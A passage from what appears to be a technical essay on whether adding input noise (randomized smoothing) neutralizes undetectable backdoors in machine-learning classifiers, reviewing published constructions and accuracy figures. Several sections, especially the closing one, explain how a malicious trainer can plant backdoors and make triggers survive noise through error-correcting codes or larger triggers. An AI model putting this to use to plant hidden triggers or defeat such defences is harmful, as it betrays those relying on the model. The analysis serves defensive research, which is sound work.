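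This version still gives useful numbers when there are few coordinates. Suppose the bank scores applications by age, income and loan amount, rescales each to between 0 and 1, and believes that L is about 2. Loans go up to $100,000, so noise with σ = 0.01 shifts the requested amount by about $1,000. A trigger in the last two digits of the amount moves the input by at most 0.1σ, so it can change the score by no more than 0.08. If applications were spread evenly, smoothing would add at most about 0.08 to the error, with up to 0.035 from the slope of the true function and up to 0.047 from noisy copies that fall outside the range.

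With many coordinates, q dominates. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every coordinate, q is about 0.8·σ·d while it is small, so the defender has to shrink the noise in proportion to 1/d to keep q small.

### Natural images and the freedom they leave the trainer

Photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, while almost every grid of random colours looks like static. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderately high σ, the distributions of natural images and their noisy copies have practically no overlap.

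This breaks step 3 of the proof. When inputs are evenly spread, a noisy copy that stays in U is itself an ordinary input, so a model that does well on ordinary inputs also does well on the copies. But noisy copies of photographs lie in a part of the input space that contains no clean test images, so the base model's clean accuracy implies nothing about its answers on the copies.

A malicious trainer can exploit the gap. A network can easily tell a noisy photograph from a clean one, for instance by averaging the differences between neighbouring pixels. So the trainer could build one part of the network to handle clean images and another to handle noisy ones. The bank's ordinary accuracy test would measure only the first part, while the smoothed model would use only the second.

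The trainer can make the second part inaccurate, so that every increase in σ greatly reduces accuracy. The robustness bound still holds, so the second part cannot make a small trigger work, but a defender who lowers σ to recover accuracy leaves the model vulnerable to a larger one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar contest, in which an attacker who knows σ plants a backdoor with larger triggers. In the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralize the backdoor also makes the model useless on clean inputs.

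### Measuring accuracy instead of assuming it

A defender does not have to accept these assumptions about the ground truth or the data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the defender can safely smooth the model first and then test whether it is still accurate. Robustness follows from the mathematics, and the defender can measure accuracy on their own labelled examples, so neither requires trusting the trainer.

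The defender has to test the smoothed model with the same σ they will use later. At 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 1,000 examples, and within about 1.4 points with 10,000. A defender who tries several noise levels and keeps the best should confirm the choice on examples they haven't used yet.

Averaging a thousand noisy copies of each of a thousand examples takes a million runs of the network. For scores, a thousand runs can be enough. By step 1 of the proof, the average error on single noisy copies is at least as large as the error of the smoothed model, so the defender can run each example once, with one draw of noise, to get an upper limit on the smoothed model's average error. If that limit is acceptable, the defender does not need to test average accuracy further.

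A good average still permits bad answers on rare inputs, as with the favoured taxpayers in the tax office example.

Goldwasser and colleagues take the experiments of Cohen and colleagues as a sign that smoothed models will be accurate in practice. But Cohen and colleagues trained their own base models on noisy images, with the same σ they used for smoothing. When they trained with a different noise level, the smoothed classifier did worse, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much. Their experiments therefore indicate how accurate smoothed models can be when the trainer cooperates, and the defender can't count on that cooperation.

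### Published accuracy figures

In these experiments, pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 means noise with a standard deviation of half the full range. A change of Euclidean size 1 is enough to move one colour value from 0 to 1, or to shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

Cohen and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with noise on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Its smoothed version classified 67% of clean photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 110-layer network got 83% at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0.

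They also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies out to a given distance. On ImageNet this was 49% at distance 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 37% at distance 1 (σ = 0.5) and 12% at distance 3 (σ = 1.0).

Networks that were not trained on noisy inputs do far worse. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 and found a clean accuracy of 49% at a low noise level, 12% at σ = 0.25 and 0% beyond that. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network dropped to around 10%, the rate for guessing, even at the lowest noise level. Nobody had tampered with these networks. A bank would see the same drop in accuracy with an ordinary network from an honest Snoogle, so the drop alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

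#### Denoisers

Salman and colleagues address the accuracy loss by putting a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote works as before. All the guarantees still hold because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base model.

One training objective for the denoisers minimized the squared difference between the cleaned image and the original. The other, called the stability objective, trained the denoiser so that the classifier gave the same answer on both images. The stability objective gave better certified accuracy, even though the cleaned images contained strange artefacts. With a denoiser, clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 rose from 12% to 60%, and certified accuracy at distance 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%.

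The defender can train a denoiser without the classifier's weights. Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers on substitute classifiers and then used them in front of networks they treated as unknown, with only slightly worse results. They did the same with the commercial image services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 noisy copies of each image. Training a plain ImageNet denoiser took about 9 hours on four graphics processors, and fine-tuning it for stability took up to 42 more hours.

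Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need for training. They used a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to estimate the noise in a picture at many noise levels. The defender picks the level that matches σ, rescales the noisy copy accordingly, and subtracts the estimated noise in a single step. Passing the denoised image to a strong off-the-shelf classifier gave 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at distance 0.5, 14 points above the previous record for any method.

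#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what goes wrong in the denoising step. If the true noise is σε and the diffusion model estimates it as σε̂, the cleaned copy is

x + σ·(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the cleaned copies moved further from the originals as σ grew, so the classifier again received images unlike those it was trained on. The proposed remedy is to search for noise that produces especially misleading cleaned copies and fine-tune the classifier on those copies.

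On ImageNet, this gave a clean accuracy of 79% at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy was 74% at distance 0.5, 64% at distance 1 and 29% at distance 3. When Hedayatnia and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues with the same classifier and no fine-tuning, they got clean accuracies of 73% and 59%. They tested on only 100 photographs, so each figure is uncertain by plus or minus 8 or 9 points, and small differences between methods may be due to chance.

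| Preparation for noise (ImageNet) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Training on noisy images, ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| Purpose-trained denoiser, ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 60% | 38% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged (rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues) | – | 73% | 59% |
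| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | – | 79% | 68% |

The later rows also benefit from a better classifier, so the table overstates what the denoisers contributed.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested high noise levels, with σ from 1.0 to 2.0, on 250 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier that is 88.6% accurate without noise. Taking five votes instead of one in the denoising step raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The extra votes mostly strengthened the majority on easy images that the classifier already got right. A defender who wants to maximize clean accuracy might therefore choose different settings from one who wants certificates.

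Noise-trained networks still lose much accuracy on harder tasks. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks that work properly only when the image carries the owner's trigger, and added noise in training to make this lock harder to break. They measured accuracy on images with the trigger, so their figures are not clean accuracies in the usual sense. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 fell from 86.2% at σ = 0.4 to 73.9% at σ = 0.9, although it reached 78.5% at 0.9 in another experiment. An ordinary ResNet-18 gets 94.2% without noise. Accuracy on a set of German traffic signs was 63% at σ = 1.5, compared with 99% for the ordinary network, and on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet it was 19% at σ = 1.4, compared with 56%.

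#### The price per answer

Voting with few noisy copies reduces accuracy only modestly. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues classified 65% of images correctly with 100 noisy copies of each image and 69% with 10,000. The smoothed classifier would have got most of the images on which the 100-copy vote gave no answer wrong anyway.

However, denoising adds to the computation needed for each noisy copy. In the ImageNet experiments of Hedayatnia and colleagues, every copy has to go through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as well as the classifier, which has 87 million.

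### Why the denoiser must be trustworthy

The robustness bound holds even if an attacker built the denoiser, because the defender adds the noise first and the denoiser cannot recover information about the trigger that the noise has destroyed.

Larger triggers are the danger because the bound does not cover them. Noise might still disable such a trigger in practice, for example if the trigger depends on exact pixel values that the noise scrambles. But a denoiser is meant to reconstruct the image the sender submitted, which includes the trigger. If enough of the trigger is still visible in the noisy copy, the denoiser may restore it and pass a working trigger to the base model.

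How likely a denoiser is to restore the trigger depends on the trigger and on how the denoiser was trained. A denoiser trained to minimize squared error produces roughly an average of the clean images that could have led to the noisy one. This average tends to lose fine, random-looking detail, because that detail can't be predicted from the rest of the image, but it keeps large, clear shapes. A denoiser trained on some images containing the trigger could learn to restore it.

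The stability objective makes this worse if the training images are contaminated, because it rewards the denoiser for preserving the classifier's output on each training image. On an image containing the trigger, the attacker chose that output, so the denoiser scores better in training by preserving the trigger's effect. The defender can avoid this by training on images from a trusted source with their own substitute classifiers, rather than downloading a denoiser from the company that supplied the suspect network.

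The defender also depends on the denoiser for accuracy, since the classifier receives only the denoiser's output. The defender can measure average accuracy by testing the complete pipeline on clean examples, as with the base model.

### Limits in high dimensions

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger certified radius. This matters because their formula for the radius doesn't contain d, and a fixed radius may seem less impressive on larger images. Suppose an image has twice the resolution in each direction, and the base model begins by averaging every two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the defender can double σ and get exactly the same answers as on the smaller image, with twice the certified radius.

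The accuracy bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, 2Lσ√d, does not account for redundancy in the input. If each pixel is copied into a block of four and the model averages each block, L halves and √d doubles. Doubling σ then leaves the smoothed model's answers the same as for the original image, but the bound is twice as large. The √d factor therefore greatly overstates the loss for redundant inputs such as photographs.

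The extra resolution helps against triggers of a fixed Euclidean size, such as a change to a fixed number of pixels, but not against a pattern that covers a fixed fraction of the picture. At twice the resolution, that pattern has four times as many pixels, so its Euclidean size doubles too.

The defender therefore cannot certify against faint changes to the whole image at any resolution. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 colour values. Shifting each by 8 steps out of 255 is hard to see, but moves the image a distance of about 12.2. With 106,000 noisy copies, the largest radius the defender can certify is about 3.9σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.1, or three times the full range of a pixel. Even the best results in the table show a large loss of accuracy at σ = 1.0. A better calculation from the same votes would not reduce the noise needed, because the certificate is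 already the best possible.

Even a small patch can be too large to certify. Turning a three-by-three-pixel square from black to white changes 27 colour values by 1 each. That is a distance of 5.2, more than the largest certifiable radius of about 3.9 at σ = 1.0.

Noise is a weaker defense for inputs without redundancy than for photographs. If every field of a loan application carries its own information, the model cannot average out the noise across fields, so adding fields does not let the bank use more noise per field. Extra fields also give an attacker more places to put a trigger. If a trigger shifts every field slightly, its Euclidean size grows like √d with the number of fields d, while the noise level σ stays the same.

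## What noise does to the known cryptographic backdoors

Most cryptographic triggers are too large for the robustness bound to limit at any noise level a defender could tolerate. Noise may still stop such a trigger, depending on how the trigger works. The signature trigger fails under far less noise than a certificate would require, but the trigger for random Fourier features works at every noise level.

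### A signature written in the signs of the coordinates

For the signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input into a message w, a single bit y, and n positions that can hold a signature. If those positions contain a valid signature on w and y, the model returns the decision y represents. To use the backdoor, Snoogle sets y to the decision the customer wants and writes a signature on w and y into the n positions, which changes at most n + 1 positions in total.

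The proof is for inputs made of bits, but it carries over to real numbers if the sign of each coordinate represents a bit. Suppose every coordinate of the triggered input is either +a or −a. Noise flips the sign of any one coordinate with probability Φ(−a/σ). The signature covers the message too, so a flip anywhere in the input invalidates it. All d signs have to survive, which happens with probability

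Φ(a/σ)^d.

The table applies this to d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The last column assumes that the base model refuses every noisy copy that lacks a valid signature.

| Noise level σ | A given sign survives | All 3,072 signs survive | Smoothed score of the triggered input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a/5 | 99.99997% | 99.9% | +1.00 |
| a/4 | 99.997% | 91% | +0.81 |
| a/3.5 | 99.98% | 49% | −0.02 |
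| a/3 | 99.87% | 1.6% | −0.97 |
| a/2 | 97.7% | practically never | −1.00 |

The trigger nearly always works at σ = a/4 and almost never works at σ = a/3. It fails at slightly lower noise when the input is longer. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, half the noisy copies lose the signature at about σ = a/4.4.

This trigger requires an exact match, so it fails if any one of its symbols changes. The security of the signature scheme guarantees this. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a scheme in which nobody without the signing key can produce a new valid message-signature pair, even by altering the signature on a message that already has one. Adding noise doesn't require the key, so if noisy copies with flipped signs passed the check with any noticeable probability, anyone could forge new signatures by adding noise to old ones. Snoogle therefore can't make the trigger tolerate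 noise by choosing a different signature scheme, but it can encode the signature with an error-correcting code.

#### How far this is from the certificate

A certificate would require much more noise than breaking the signature does. For a 512-bit signature, about half of the coordinates already have the right sign by chance, so Snoogle has to flip about 256, and each flip moves a coordinate by 2a. The trigger size is then 2a·√256 = 32a. For the robustness bound to keep the possible change in the score below 0.4, σ must be about twice the trigger size, or 64a. Even the certificate for class labels requires σ of about 8a when 106,000 noisy copies all agree. Yet half the noisy copies lose the signature when σ is less than 1% of the trigger size.

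Each coordinate keeps its sign 97.7% of the time at σ = a/2, but only 50.6% of the time at σ = 64a. The second rate is close to chance, so at that noise level a model could recover very little from an input without redundancy.

Image classifiers can tolerate noise at level a/2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the model counts values above ½ as positive, a is at most ½, so a/2 is at most 0.25. Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks still classified 77% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at that level. Real photographs are also harder for Snoogle than the inputs assumed in the table, because many of their pixels are close to ½ and change sign under very little noise. Snoogle could push those pixels away from ½, but that would make the trigger larger and easier to see.

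Snoogle could also sign less of the input. If only 612 signs had to survive the noise, all of them would do so in 44% of noisy copies at σ = a/3, but in fewer than one in a million at σ = a/2. However, each signature would then be valid for every input with the same signed part, so customers could copy signatures from each other.

Goldwasser and colleagues also mention storing the entire signature in one coordinate when inputs are real-valued. This is much less robust to noise, because the signature would occupy hundreds of binary digits of a single number, and noise in a late digit is enough to ruin it.

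#### Fragile parts in the published network

The paper shows how to build the verification step from ordinary network units, but one of these units is more sensitive to noise than the signature is. To compute "x and y" for two bits, the unit adds them and fires if the total is at least 2. When both bits are 1, the total is exactly 2, so noise of any size pushes it below the threshold half the time. The network would therefore lose its backdoor at noise levels far below a/4. Snoogle can easily fix this by lowering the threshold to 1.5.

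Another version of the network uses signatures based on lattice problems. The message and signature must satisfy a set of equations modulo some number q, and sine units test whether each equation holds approximately. This tolerance doesn't absorb noise. The scheme is secure only because a forger cannot find even approximate solutions, so a noisy copy with flipped bits will practically never satisfy the equations, even approximately.

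Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler warm-up version without signatures. It divides the coordinates into n groups and checks whether the number of positive coordinates in each group is odd or even, as prescribed by a secret list. Any input can be made to pass by flipping at most one sign in each group. Snoogle would naturally flip the coordinate closest to zero, since changing 0.01 to −0.01 hardly moves the input. But a coordinate of that size flips back in 16% of noisy copies when σ is 0.01. A larger change would survive noise more often but be easier to see.

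### A trigger that flips every noisy copy

The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features doesn't depend on exact symbols, and noise affects it very differently. Each hidden unit of this one-layer network computes a feature

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a vector of random weights and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The network forms a weighted sum S(x) of these features and returns its sign. An honest trainer draws every coordinate of g from a standard normal distribution.

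A malicious trainer picks a secret vector bk, which is zero in all but a few positions. The trainer then draws each weight vector g from a distribution that makes ⟨g, bk⟩ very close to a half-integer, such as ½ or −3/2. The weight vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers, which is why the distribution is known as "Gaussian pancakes". Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell these weights from those of an honest trainer.

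The key holder triggers the backdoor by adding bk to the input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine feature by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of each feature and therefore of their weighted sum.

What smoothing does to this trigger follows from the construction, though the paper doesn't claim it. The cosines flip wherever the input happens to be, so they also flip at a noisy copy:

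1. For any input x and any noise vector t, S(x + bk + t) equals −S(x + t) up to a tiny error, because ⟨g, bk⟩ is close to a half-integer but not exactly one.
2. If S(x + t) is further from zero than this error, the base model gives opposite answers at x + t and x + bk + t.
3. Averaging over t gives h̃(x + bk) = −h̃(x).

The smoothed model therefore has the same backdoor as the base model, at every σ. If an application gets a smoothed score of −0.8, the triggered version gets +0.8.

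Step 2 needs a margin, meaning that |S(x)| must stay above some small minimum. Goldwasser and colleagues assume this for all valid inputs, but smoothing also requires it for their noisy copies. If a share q of the noisy copies falls below the minimum, the two smoothed scores can differ from exact opposites by up to 2q. The attacker can make q small by placing ⟨g, bk⟩ closer to a half-integer. A network that returns a smooth score instead of a sign needs no margin, as long as reversing S reverses the score.

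#### The price of disarming it

The robustness bound still applies, and it leads to an odd conclusion. The smoothed scores at x and x + bk differ by 2|h̃(x)|, since they are opposites. The bound limits this difference to 0.80·‖bk‖/σ, so

|h̃(x)| ≤ 0.40 · ‖bk‖ / σ

for every clean input x, plus q if some noisy copies lack the margin. Noise that is strong enough to limit the trigger's effect also forces all the clean scores towards zero. The exact form of the bound gives the following limits.

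| Noise level σ | Largest possible clean score (sign ignored) |
| --- | --- |
| ¼ of the key's norm | 0.95 |
| ½ of the key's norm | 0.68 |
| the key's norm | 0.38 |
| twice the key's norm | 0.20 |
| 10 times the key's norm | 0.04 |

If a bank decides applications automatically only when the score's absolute value is at least 0.5, then once σ exceeds about 0.74 times the key's norm, no score reaches that threshold and a loan officer has to read every application. At lower noise levels, the bank may still decide some applications automatically, and the trigger reverses every one of those decisions.

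The sign of a small score, such as 0.04, can still be right, so the bank could try to recover accuracy by running more noisy copies. But the trigger reverses that sign too, so any accuracy the bank recovers this way also helps the key holder.

An honestly trained Fourier network must be almost as fragile under noise as a backdoored one. A tester who holds the weights can estimate smoothed scores efficiently, so if honest networks kept large scores at noise levels where backdoored networks cannot, the tester could tell them apart, which would contradict the proof of undetectability. The loss of clean accuracy therefore gives the bank no evidence that its network is backdoored.

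#### Why this is consistent with the smoothing theorem

The accuracy half of the smoothing theorem gives little assurance against such a collapse, because it assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a region U and that f* is L-Lipschitz, and a Fourier backdoor fits these assumptions badly.

Suppose that x and x + bk are both ordinary inputs. The base model answers +1 at one and −1 at the other, but the truth changes by at most L·‖bk‖ between them. The model's errors at the two points therefore add up to at least 2 − L·‖bk‖. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that stay in U when someone adds the key. Pairing up the points, and allowing for the fact that one point can belong to two pairs, gives

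ℓ₁(h, f*) ≥ p · (1 − L·‖bk‖/2).

If the base model has an average error of 0.1 and the truth changes by at most 0.1 over the length of the key, p is at most about 0.105, so adding the key must move at least 89% of ordinary inputs out of U.

A backdoored model can therefore be accurate only if U is narrow in the direction of the key. If U is a single block without gaps, noise strong enough to blur the key will usually also move most noisy copies outside U. The version of the accuracy bound that does not set the model to 0 outside U is then useless, because its term for those copies is too large.

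If U is wide instead, the assumptions can hold, but the base model's error is close to 1. By the theorem, smoothing adds little to that error.

#### The key is long compared with what the model can learn

For honest weights, the average product of the features of two inputs at distance r is proportional to exp(−2π²r²). At r = 0.5, this is less than 1% of its value at r = 0, so a Fourier model can generalize from one input only to others within roughly half a unit of it.

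The key is much longer than that. It has d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and a norm of 2·d^(1/(2c)), where c is a whole number that the attacker chooses. With d = 3,072 and c = 2, that gives about 55 nonzero coordinates and a norm of about 15. Nothing in honest training requires the outputs at two points so far apart to be related.

Much less noise is enough to destroy the features. Averaging a feature over the noise multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²‖g‖²), where ‖g‖² is about d. With 3,072 coordinates, σ = 0.0034 halves every feature and σ = 0.01 leaves 0.2% of it. The weighted sum still varies as much as before between noisy copies, so its sign soon becomes nearly random. The key's norm is more than 4,000 times the noise level that halves the features.

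This probably also explains why an attacker without the key can outdo the key holder on this backdoor, an observation that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If the model's output varies over fractions of a unit, an attacker who follows its slope should need a much shorter step than the key holder does. Adding noise may block some of those short steps, but the key still works.

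### A network that measures length

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box backdoor, for a one-layer network of rectifier units. A unit with weights g outputs ⟨g, x⟩ for input x if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages the outputs of all its units and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ. In the backdoored version, the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction ν than along any other. This direction has only a few nonzero coordinates, and finding it means solving the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe is infeasible for suitable settings. The key holder adds λν to the input, for some length λ. This makes ⟨g, x⟩ vary more across the units, which raises their average output above τ. The trigger can only change answers from −1 to +1.

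In this construction, the network's output depends mostly on the length of its input. With honest random weights and many units, the average output for an input z is close to 0.40·‖z‖. Ordinary inputs have length 1, but noisy copies have length √(1 + σ²d). With d = 3,072 coordinates, every noisy copy crosses even a threshold of 1 once σ is a little above 0.042. The smoothed model then answers +1 (loan approved) for nearly every input, triggered or not.

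The defender could rescale each noisy copy to length 1, but this would shrink the trigger and the ordinary content of the input by the same factor.

The key gives its holder little advantage. If the extra variance along ν equals the normal variance, the key holder needs to move the input by about 1.6 to reach a threshold of 1. Someone without the key can multiply the whole input by 2.5, which moves it by only 1.5. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimize this construction and offer it mainly to show that the approach is general.

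### Different inputs, nearly the same output

Smoothing limits how much the output can change between nearby inputs, but the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues makes distant inputs give nearly the same output. An attacker could use it to get a forbidden image past a filter by giving it almost the same output as a harmless one.

The networks they study begin with a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input coordinates to a much smaller number m. The rest of the network, g, can be any function that neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. To plant the backdoor, the trainer does the following:

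1. Draw a secret vector z, each of whose n coordinates is +1 or −1 at random.
2. Draw the rows of A from the usual normal distribution, but only from those rows whose product with z is almost zero.
3. Train the rest of the network in the ordinary way.

Az is therefore almost zero, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same input for x and x + z. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who doesn't know z cannot feasibly find any such pair.

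Adding noise t doesn't help. The two noisy copies reach g as Ax + At and Ax + At + Az, which still differ only by Az. If g is β-Lipschitz, the outputs differ by at most β·‖Az‖ for every noise vector, and so do their averages:

‖F̃(x + z) − F̃(x)‖ ≤ β · ‖Az‖ at every σ,

where F̃ is the smoothed version of the whole network. The robustness bound is no obstacle to this attack, because it only sets an upper limit on how far apart the two outputs can be.

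The collisions are extremely close. In one experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, ‖Az‖ was 1.6·10⁻¹⁰ for the planted vector, while the best vector Bogdanov and colleagues found with three standard search methods gave 0.03. They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier on top of that layer reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. When they rescaled the images towards grey to leave room for the trigger, accuracy fell to about 86.5%. They did not test input noise, but such a test would add little to what the inequality already shows.

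Adding noise to the weights should work better. If the defender adds private noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every entry of A, its product with z becomes random. In the example with n = 100 and m = 10, the norm of that product would be about 0.3, ten times the 0.03 found by searching without the key. The key holder would lose the advantage, and the network may lose little accuracy because the change to the weights is small. These estimates are calculated from the construction and would need testing on a trained network.

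### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

The constructions so far allow exact statements about noise because their triggers act through a simple formula. The backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues plant in pre-trained image classifiers does not. They treat the classifier as a feature encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a few ordinary layers that turn this list into a class. The attacker leaves the encoder alone and proceeds in three stages:

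1. Pick a few of the encoder's outputs at random, and use gradient descent to find a faint pattern that raises them when added to any image. No pixel value may change by more than 24/255.
2. In each layer after the encoder, alter a small set of columns of the weight matrix so that the raised outputs raise a few chosen outputs of the next layer. Random noise added to the same columns hides the alteration.
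3. In the last layer, give the strongest response to the class that the attacker wants.

The random noise in the second stage is in the weights, not the input, and is part of the attack.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on the CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) data sets. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column shows how often the same pattern led the original, clean classifier to predict the target class.

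| Data set and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success | Success on the clean network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
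| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
| SVHN, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The convolutional networks lose 6 to 9 points of accuracy, which a buyer without the original network cannot notice. The attack's success on traffic signs varies widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points, but the attacker can try several random choices and deliver the network that works best.

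#### What noise might do to the faint pattern

A certificate can't cover this trigger. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 24/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.2. To certify against a change that large, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation (σ) of at least 1.3, even if all 106,000 noisy copies agreed. At σ = 1.0, the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues were already down to 47% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

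There are reasons to doubt that lower noise levels would disable the trigger as they do the signature. The pattern's signal is the sum of many small contributions, so losing some of them weakens it only gradually, whereas a signature needs every symbol. At σ = 0.25, a pattern of size 5.2 is 21 times the standard deviation of the noise along the pattern's direction, so somebody who knew the pattern could find it in a noisy copy with near certainty. If the encoder responded to the pattern linearly, noise would not change its average response.

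Real encoders are not linear, though, and even low noise can reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to chance accuracy. Noise that does this could easily also disrupt the encoder's response to the pattern, but that wouldn't help the defender, who needs a model that works.

The defender has better prospects with a trustworthy denoiser in front of the classifier. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 0.094, well below a σ of 0.25, so the denoiser will probably remove much of it along with the noise. How much survives would have to be tested, and it may differ between encoders because the attacker optimizes the pattern separately for each one.

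#### Noise in the weights, and noise used to search

Choudhary and colleagues evaluated several defences, including three detectors and fine-tuning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored networks from clean ones with the same kind of noise in their weights. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data for 20 epochs cut the trigger's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but left it at 99% or more for the small convolutional network and the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10.

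Eggen and colleagues build a related backdoor along a direction the network has already learned. They add a linear layer just before the output and train the network normally. Then they fit a simple classifier that separates the activations of a source class from those of a target class, and keep only its largest coefficients as the secret key. They stretch the layer's weights along this key and merge the layer into the output layer, which restores the network's original shape. The trigger is an optimized pattern that pushes images of the source class across the boundary to the target class.

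They report that the attack withstands five defences unless the defender damages the model beyond use. One defence adds noise to the weights, not to the input. Another, SmoothInv, runs the network on noisy copies of an image and uses the resulting smoothed classifier to reconstruct the trigger, by searching for a change to the image that leads to a given class. If SmoothInv fails, this shows only that the search didn't find a usable trigger. The real trigger might still fail when the defender averages over noisy copies.

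### Experiments that would settle it

The Fourier backdoor would be the easiest to test. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* built it with the Python libraries numpy and scipy and no cryptographic software. One of its two methods for drawing the weights generates random vectors and keeps only those whose product with the key is close enough to a half-integer. The other uses a formula to sample from the exact distribution, which avoids discarding many vectors when the required precision is high. The paper's tests compare backdoored and clean models.

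To add smoothing, an experimenter would average the model's outputs over noisy copies of x and over noisy copies of x + bk, then compare the two averages. The derivation above predicts that they will be opposites at every σ, apart from sampling error and noisy copies that lack the margin. A clear departure would mean that the margin assumption often fails away from ordinary inputs. Using the same noise vectors for both averages would make the comparison more precise, though a real defender must draw new ones.

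No formula predicts how noise affects the image classifiers, so measurements matter more. An experimenter would raise σ in steps and record clean accuracy and trigger success at each one, with and without a denoiser. Noise is useful only if trigger success falls at a clearly lower σ than clean accuracy does.

The success rate alone could mislead. A network that fails under noise often gives the same class to nearly every image, and if that class is the attacker's target, the trigger will appear to succeed nearly every time. The experimenter should also count how often noisy images without the trigger land in the target class. Such a comparison matters even without noise. On house numbers, the pattern sent 28.6% of images to the target class in a small convolutional network that had no backdoor (last column of the table above).

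## Triggers that survive noise, by coding or by training

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their defence does not give absolute immunity, because it works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is and adds more noise than that. A malicious trainer who knows σ can respond with a larger trigger or one that changes a different number of coordinates.

The signature backdoor can survive noise with a modest redesign. In its plain form, it fails if noise flips a single sign. But Snoogle can write the signature with an error-correcting code, which spreads each bit over many coordinates so that the bit can be recovered even when some of them are wrong. The simplest code repeats every bit and takes a majority vote. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, enough to repeat each bit of a 512-bit signature 293 times. Suppose the trigger adds an amount a to a colour value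 to write a 1 and subtracts a to write a 0. Ignoring interference from the photograph's own colour values, all 512 bits would survive in about 86% of noisy copies at σ = 4a. Without a code, half the copies lose the signature at σ = a/4.4.

Coding does not weaken the proof that a tester with only query access can't find the backdoor. The decoder runs efficiently, so a tester who found an input that set off the coded trigger could run the decoder on it to get a forged signature. Anyone who reads the weights can still find the mechanism.

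The signed message must also survive the noise. In the original construction, the signature covers the rest of the input, which the noise alters. Snoogle could instead sign a coarse summary of the input that noise barely changes, such as the average brightness of large blocks. Or it could put a short random message and its signature in the trigger, but then a customer could copy the whole pattern from one application to another. Both options slightly weaken the trigger's protection against copying, because anyone with one triggered input can alter it slightly and get another that works.

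### How large a coded trigger must be

Repetition is an inefficient code. Information theory gives the size of the best possible code, but not a way to build it. Suppose again that the trigger adds +a or −a to each of d coordinates and the model uses only the sign of each noisy coordinate.

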